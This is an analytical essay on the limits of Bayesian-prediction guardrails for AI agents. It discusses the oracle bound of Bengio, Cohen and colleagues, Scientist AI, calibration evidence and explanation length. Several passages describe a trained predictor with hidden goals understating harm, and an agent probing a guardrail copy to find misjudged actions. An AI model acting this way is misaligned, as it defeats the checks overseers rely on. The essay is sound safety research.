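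The ideal predictor's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, and a network usually lacks this property too. Its output layer normally keeps every probability a little below 1. If it never gives the right symbol a probability above 0.9999, its loss is at least 144 bits per million observations, even on a sequence of all zeros, so its total loss grows without bound.

A network also reports no weights on hypotheses, and its predictions alone don't determine them.

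A finite mixture can restore one guarantee. If we give half the weight to a network that predicts bits and half to context tree weighting, the mixture's total loss is at most 1 bit more than that of either, on every sequence. The mixture can then benefit from the network on patterns that no proof covers, and its loss over a million observations is still at most about 48 bits more than that of any source with four contexts.

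The table compares the methods. In it, n is the number of observations.

| Predictor | Class covered | Guarantee | Cost | Outside the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of N predictors | The N predictors | Regret of at most log₂ N bits with equal weights, on every sequence | Running all N | As bad as the best member, give or take log₂ N bits |
| Context tree weighting | Sources that depend on at most the last D bits | Regret of about (k/2) log₂ n bits against k contexts, on every sequence | D + 1 updates per observation | May lose about 1 bit per observation on a simple pattern |
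| Speed prior, variant of Filan and colleagues | Sources that programs can compute in polynomial time | Regret that grows with log n | Up to doubly exponential time | Bound becomes useless for very slow sources |
| Logical induction | Polynomial-time traders | No unlimited profits from limited risk | Computable but impractical | Slower traders may profit without limit |
| Network trained on random programs | Programs like those in training | Small extra error on average, if training comes close to the optimum | Expensive training, then cheap predictions | No bound; transformers failed on longer sequences |

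## What may AI designs built on Bayesian prediction claim?

Several proposals for safe AI use a Bayesian predictor as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose the predictor reports: "Probability of harm 0.1%, and no simpler theory fits the data." A reader could take this to mean any of the following:

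- The average over the system's theories, weighted by their posteriors, is 0.1 per cent.
- The true probability of harm is at most 0.1 per cent.
- The system has computed its posterior accurately.
- About one in a thousand actions with this rating cause harm.
- No theory with a shorter description fits the data.

### World models and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general form for such proposals. Each system must have a "quantitative safety guarantee" based on three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models.

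This definition does not specify a hypothesis class or a prior, so it proves nothing by itself. Given a particular model, the verifier can prove a theorem about that model. Designers still have to assume that the model includes every relevant effect of the system, and they can only hope that someone can build such a model for an open-ended environment.

A verifier can avoid approving harmful actions by approving only those it can prove safe, but it will also block some harmless ones. Suppose an action starts a program and causes harm if and only if the program halts. A verifier that approved every harmless action of this kind and rejected every harmful one would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

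*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that learn models with a measurable error, but still presents verifiable world models as a goal for the next generation of agents. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and execution, as Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. Even if an accurate model gives the correct risk for a planned action, say 0.1 per cent, that figure might be wrong for what the machine actually does.

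### An average can hide a dangerous theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, seek "a probabilistic guarantee that would apply in every context". Their hypothesis class can be any countable list of theories that each assign probabilities to observations and to harm. The prior can be any that gives the true theory positive weight.

Suppose theory A has a posterior of 0.9995 and gives an action a 0.05 per cent chance of causing harm. Theory B has a posterior of 0.0005 and predicts harm with certainty. The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.1 per cent, but if B is true, the action is certain to cause harm.

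The main theorem gives an upper bound instead of an average:

1. Choose δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and a number α smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight.
2. Rank the theories by posterior. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Report the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives.

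With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories.

The guarantee at the end of the section on calibration ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior always stays above α. When it does, the true theory is always among those kept, because the combined posterior in step 2 never exceeds 1.

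If the true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and δ is 1 per cent, α must be below 0.00001. Both A and B then pass the test, and the system has to report a bound of 100 per cent. It could report a bound of 0.1 per cent only if no kept theory gave a higher figure.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no ranking. This bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. Here it equals 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For independent observations from a fixed source, they prove that the theory with the largest product eventually gives a valid bound, but they do not establish how much data this takes.

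They tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine that has ten levers and explodes if a reward is too high. The agent is given ten binary features of each lever but not which features raise the reward, so there are 1,024 possible theories. With a uniform prior and a δ of 5 per cent, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action. When α was large, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average.

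Even a valid bound of 0.1 per cent on the probability of harm applies to only one action at a time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 63 per cent.

### When the true theory is missing

The oracle theorem fails if the true theory is not on the list. For example, if every theory omits a slow chemical reaction that will cause an explosion, they may all give a probability of harm of 0.1 per cent, and even the highest figure will be too low.

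Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. The bound can still fail, because a theory can predict ordinary observations well but be wrong about a rare disaster. They list as an open problem how to avoid needing a single theory that models the whole world correctly.

To choose α, the designers also have to assume a minimum prior weight for the true theory. If the weights are 2^(−length) and they assume that the true theory takes at most 1,000 bits, α must be about 10^(−303) for a δ of 1 per cent. The number of kept theories could then reach about 10^303.

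The agent in Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers a set of probable world models and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward. It can also leave the decision to a mentor when its models disagree. If the true model is in the agent's model class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably avoid causing certain kinds of unprecedented event, and in the long run it will do at least about as well as the mentor.

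*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), which they wrote with Neel Nanda, applies a similar idea to imitation. The oracle's ranking rule also comes from this paper. Suppose one plausible model of a human demonstrator gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator takes the lower probability for each action, 0.5 and 0.3, and in the remaining 20 per cent of cases asks the demonstrator what to do. As long as the true model is among those considered, the imitator is never more likely to choose either action without asking than the demonstrator is to choose it.

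AI agents built on Bayesian prediction can use a mixture over programs that gives shorter programs more weight. The guarantees for these agents are theorems about an idealised agent, and they assume that the mixture contains the true model. Whether a practical approximation would keep the guarantees is an open engineering question.

### Can the system compute its posterior?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio set up a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes the aim as an AI that provides "Bayesian posterior probabilities for statements, given other statements". In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide the design into a generator of ideas and a neutral estimator that assesses them.

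Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed formal account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor's hypotheses are causal models, which are programs that specify how the truth of each statement depends on other statements and on chance. The prior gives every such model a positive weight, and they suggest giving more weight to models with shorter descriptions. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor treats a claim as evidence to explain and not as a fact.

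AI designs built on Bayesian prediction require the hypothesis class to contain a correct model of the world. To support this assumption, proponents argue from the Church–Turing thesis that programs can express every known scientific model. That is a good reason to use a broad class, but it doesn't show that any program models the world correctly, or that such a program would have enough prior weight to be useful.

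A class this broad also makes the exact posterior uncomputable. For any computable sequence of true and false statements, one of the causal models is a program that fixes its answers in advance. This model has positive weight, so the exact predictions converge on that sequence, but Putnam's argument shows that no program's predictions converge on every computable sequence. For one dataset and a finite set of questions, a table of correct posteriors exists, but no method can find it for every dataset.

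Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "an idealized intractable target in general" and leave it to future work to quantify the effect of limited computation. They assume that with enough training, the predictor will get close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it receives in use. This assumption is compatible with uncomputability, but as with the universal prior, the estimates have no general error bound. The safety margins that Bengio and colleagues recommend depend on such a bound, so designers need either a smaller class of hypotheses or a further assumption about the error.

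They prove from the convergence assumption that the predictor will rarely be much more confident than the posterior. For example, the proportion of questions on which the predictor reports a probability below 0.5 per cent while the posterior is above 1 per cent tends to zero with more training. Because this is a proportion of all questions, a large share of the predictor's reassuring answers (those below 0.5 per cent) can still be wrong. If the predictor gives a reassuring answer on one question in 1,000 and makes this error on one in 2,000, half of its reassuring answers are wrong.

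A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* goes further and says that when such a system "expresses high confidence, we can trust it". The theorem does not support this for individual answers after finite training. The risk is greater if an agent searches for actions that the guardrail misjudges. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 100,000 would get about ten approved on average. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024, and the 2026 safety argument excludes adversarial queries.

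A universal mixture causes a related problem for the oracle bound. Some programs with enough prior weight to matter will still be running when the system has to answer. Unless the system can rule them out, it must assume that one of them might predict harm with certainty, which makes the bound 100 per cent.

### Could training produce a dangerous predictor?

An inaccurate predictor is one risk. Another is that training produces a predictor with hidden goals, which reports 0.1 per cent because it wants the action to go ahead. The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses this possibility. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, deploying it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. The theorem is

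probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands by training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

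The inequality is simple arithmetic, so the safety case depends on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If harm required 40 independent errors, each with a probability of 1/2, only about one predictor in a trillion would make them all. But a single flaw could cause all 40 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that R could be much larger if dangerous errors lie along directions in which the network can change a lot without affecting its loss.

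Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because of what they call consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Training therefore does not directly favour dangerous predictors, but it could still favour them by accident if they share some feature that it does reward. They propose testing for this by checking whether measurements such as gradients can identify dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. They give no measured value for C or R.

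LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The theorem measures danger by the exact posterior, not by the true state of the world, and it does not cover honest mistakes. With inadequate data, a predictor could meet every condition of the theorem and still give a harmful action a 0.1 per cent probability of harm.

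### Do one in a thousand such actions cause harm?

No computable forecaster can guarantee calibration on every sequence, but a forecaster's record can provide evidence of how well calibrated it is. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 3,000 independent actions a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and none did. We can then be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm for actions of this kind is at most 0.1 per cent. With only 100 such actions, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3 per cent.

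Measurements of language models show how much calibration depends on the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) measured calibration on a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after further training to make it a better assistant.

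Long Phan and colleagues (2025) tested later models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions written by experts, and asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o answered about 3 per cent of the questions correctly, and its calibration error, this time a root-mean-square average, was about 90 percentage points. Part of the reason is that the organisers had kept only questions that leading models failed to answer correctly, so models that gave confident answers were especially likely to have large calibration errors.

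These models are now old, and the two tests used different measures. But the results illustrate why a good score supports claims only about similar questions chosen in a similar way. A designer can't assume that the average error of 0.007 on exam questions also holds for predictions about the consequences of an agent's actions. Even if it did, that error, 0.7 percentage points, would be seven times the guardrail's figure of 0.1 per cent.

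### "No simpler theory fits the data"

This claim requires a lower bound on complexity, so the system can certify it only in special cases, such as a small class of programs with a time limit. In Scientist AI, the system would also have to recognise when different programs describe the same causal model, which Bengio and colleagues say the predictor must learn.

Even if the claim were true, it would not support the figure of 0.1 per cent. Suppose theories A and B fit the data equally well, the prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, and A's posterior is about 2,000 times B's. B's description is then about 11 bits longer than A's. B still accounts for half of the reported probability of harm, even though A may well be the simplest theory that fits.

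### How short can a complete explanation be?

Suzuki and Wang (2026) also use Kolmogorov complexity to argue, in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful, in their sense, if a fixed program can use it to calculate all the system's output probabilities to any accuracy. The system's own code and weights meet this definition, so the question is how short a completely faithful explanation can be.

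Leaving aside a constant and a small logarithmic term, their theorem is

log loss on output y + length of the explanation in bits ≥ complexity of y given input x.

This holds because a program can use the explanation to calculate the output probabilities, and then use those probabilities to encode y in about as many bits as the log loss. The explanation and the code together are therefore enough to print y.

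The inequality is sound, but it requires a long explanation only when the output is complex and the system predicts it with low loss. If the correct output is a million fair coin flips, its complexity is about a million bits, but so is the log loss of the best predictor. "Toss a fair coin" can therefore be a complete explanation of a system that performs as well as possible.

The bound also can't be much greater than the length of the output y, since a program can always contain a copy of y and print it. For a 500-character answer, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than 500 characters, and for a single figure such as 0.1 per cent, it requires almost no explanation.

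Treating many questions as one input gives a stronger result. Suppose the answers to a million questions contain 20 bits each that no short program could generate, and the system's loss is 1 bit per answer. A complete explanation of the system then needs at least about 19 million bits, or 2.7 million characters. This supports Suzuki and Wang's conclusion for systems that can answer questions about many unrelated facts.

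Suzuki and Wang concede that their measure of how complex a real environment is has "little hope of being computable in practice", and they treat the complexity of language tasks as a hypothesis. Their theorem doesn't cover explanations that are only approximately faithful. The theorem is a good reason not to demand a short and complete account of a large model, but a regulator could still ask for an accurate explanation of a particular decision.

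### Does uncomputability matter for finite machines?

One objection to all these limits is that real computers are finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so if it runs for more than 2^n steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never halt. The halting problem is therefore solvable for any machine with a known amount of memory. We could also compute the exact complexity of a string relative to such machines, and the exact posterior over a finite list of them.

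The objection is correct about computability and useful to designers, because a guardrail for a small device with known states can have a complete list of theories, computable posteriors and a valid error bound. The computation becomes impractical for anything larger. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, so running it until a state must repeat is infeasible.

Several of the limits also have versions for finite machines. Putnam's adversary and the one that defeats calibration both work against any deterministic predictor on a real computer, and they need only slightly more time and memory than the predictor. An agent with a copy of the guardrail can test its actions on the copy and submit only the ones that pass. These arguments don't require infinite time or any unproved assumption.

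Other finite versions of these limits rest on unproved assumptions. The limit on fast inference in Bayesian networks depends on some problems in NP having no fast method, and the limit on certifying time-bounded complexity depends on the existence of one-way functions. Most researchers accept these assumptions. If they are false, efficient methods might exist for some of these tasks, but adversaries that copy a predictor would still be possible.
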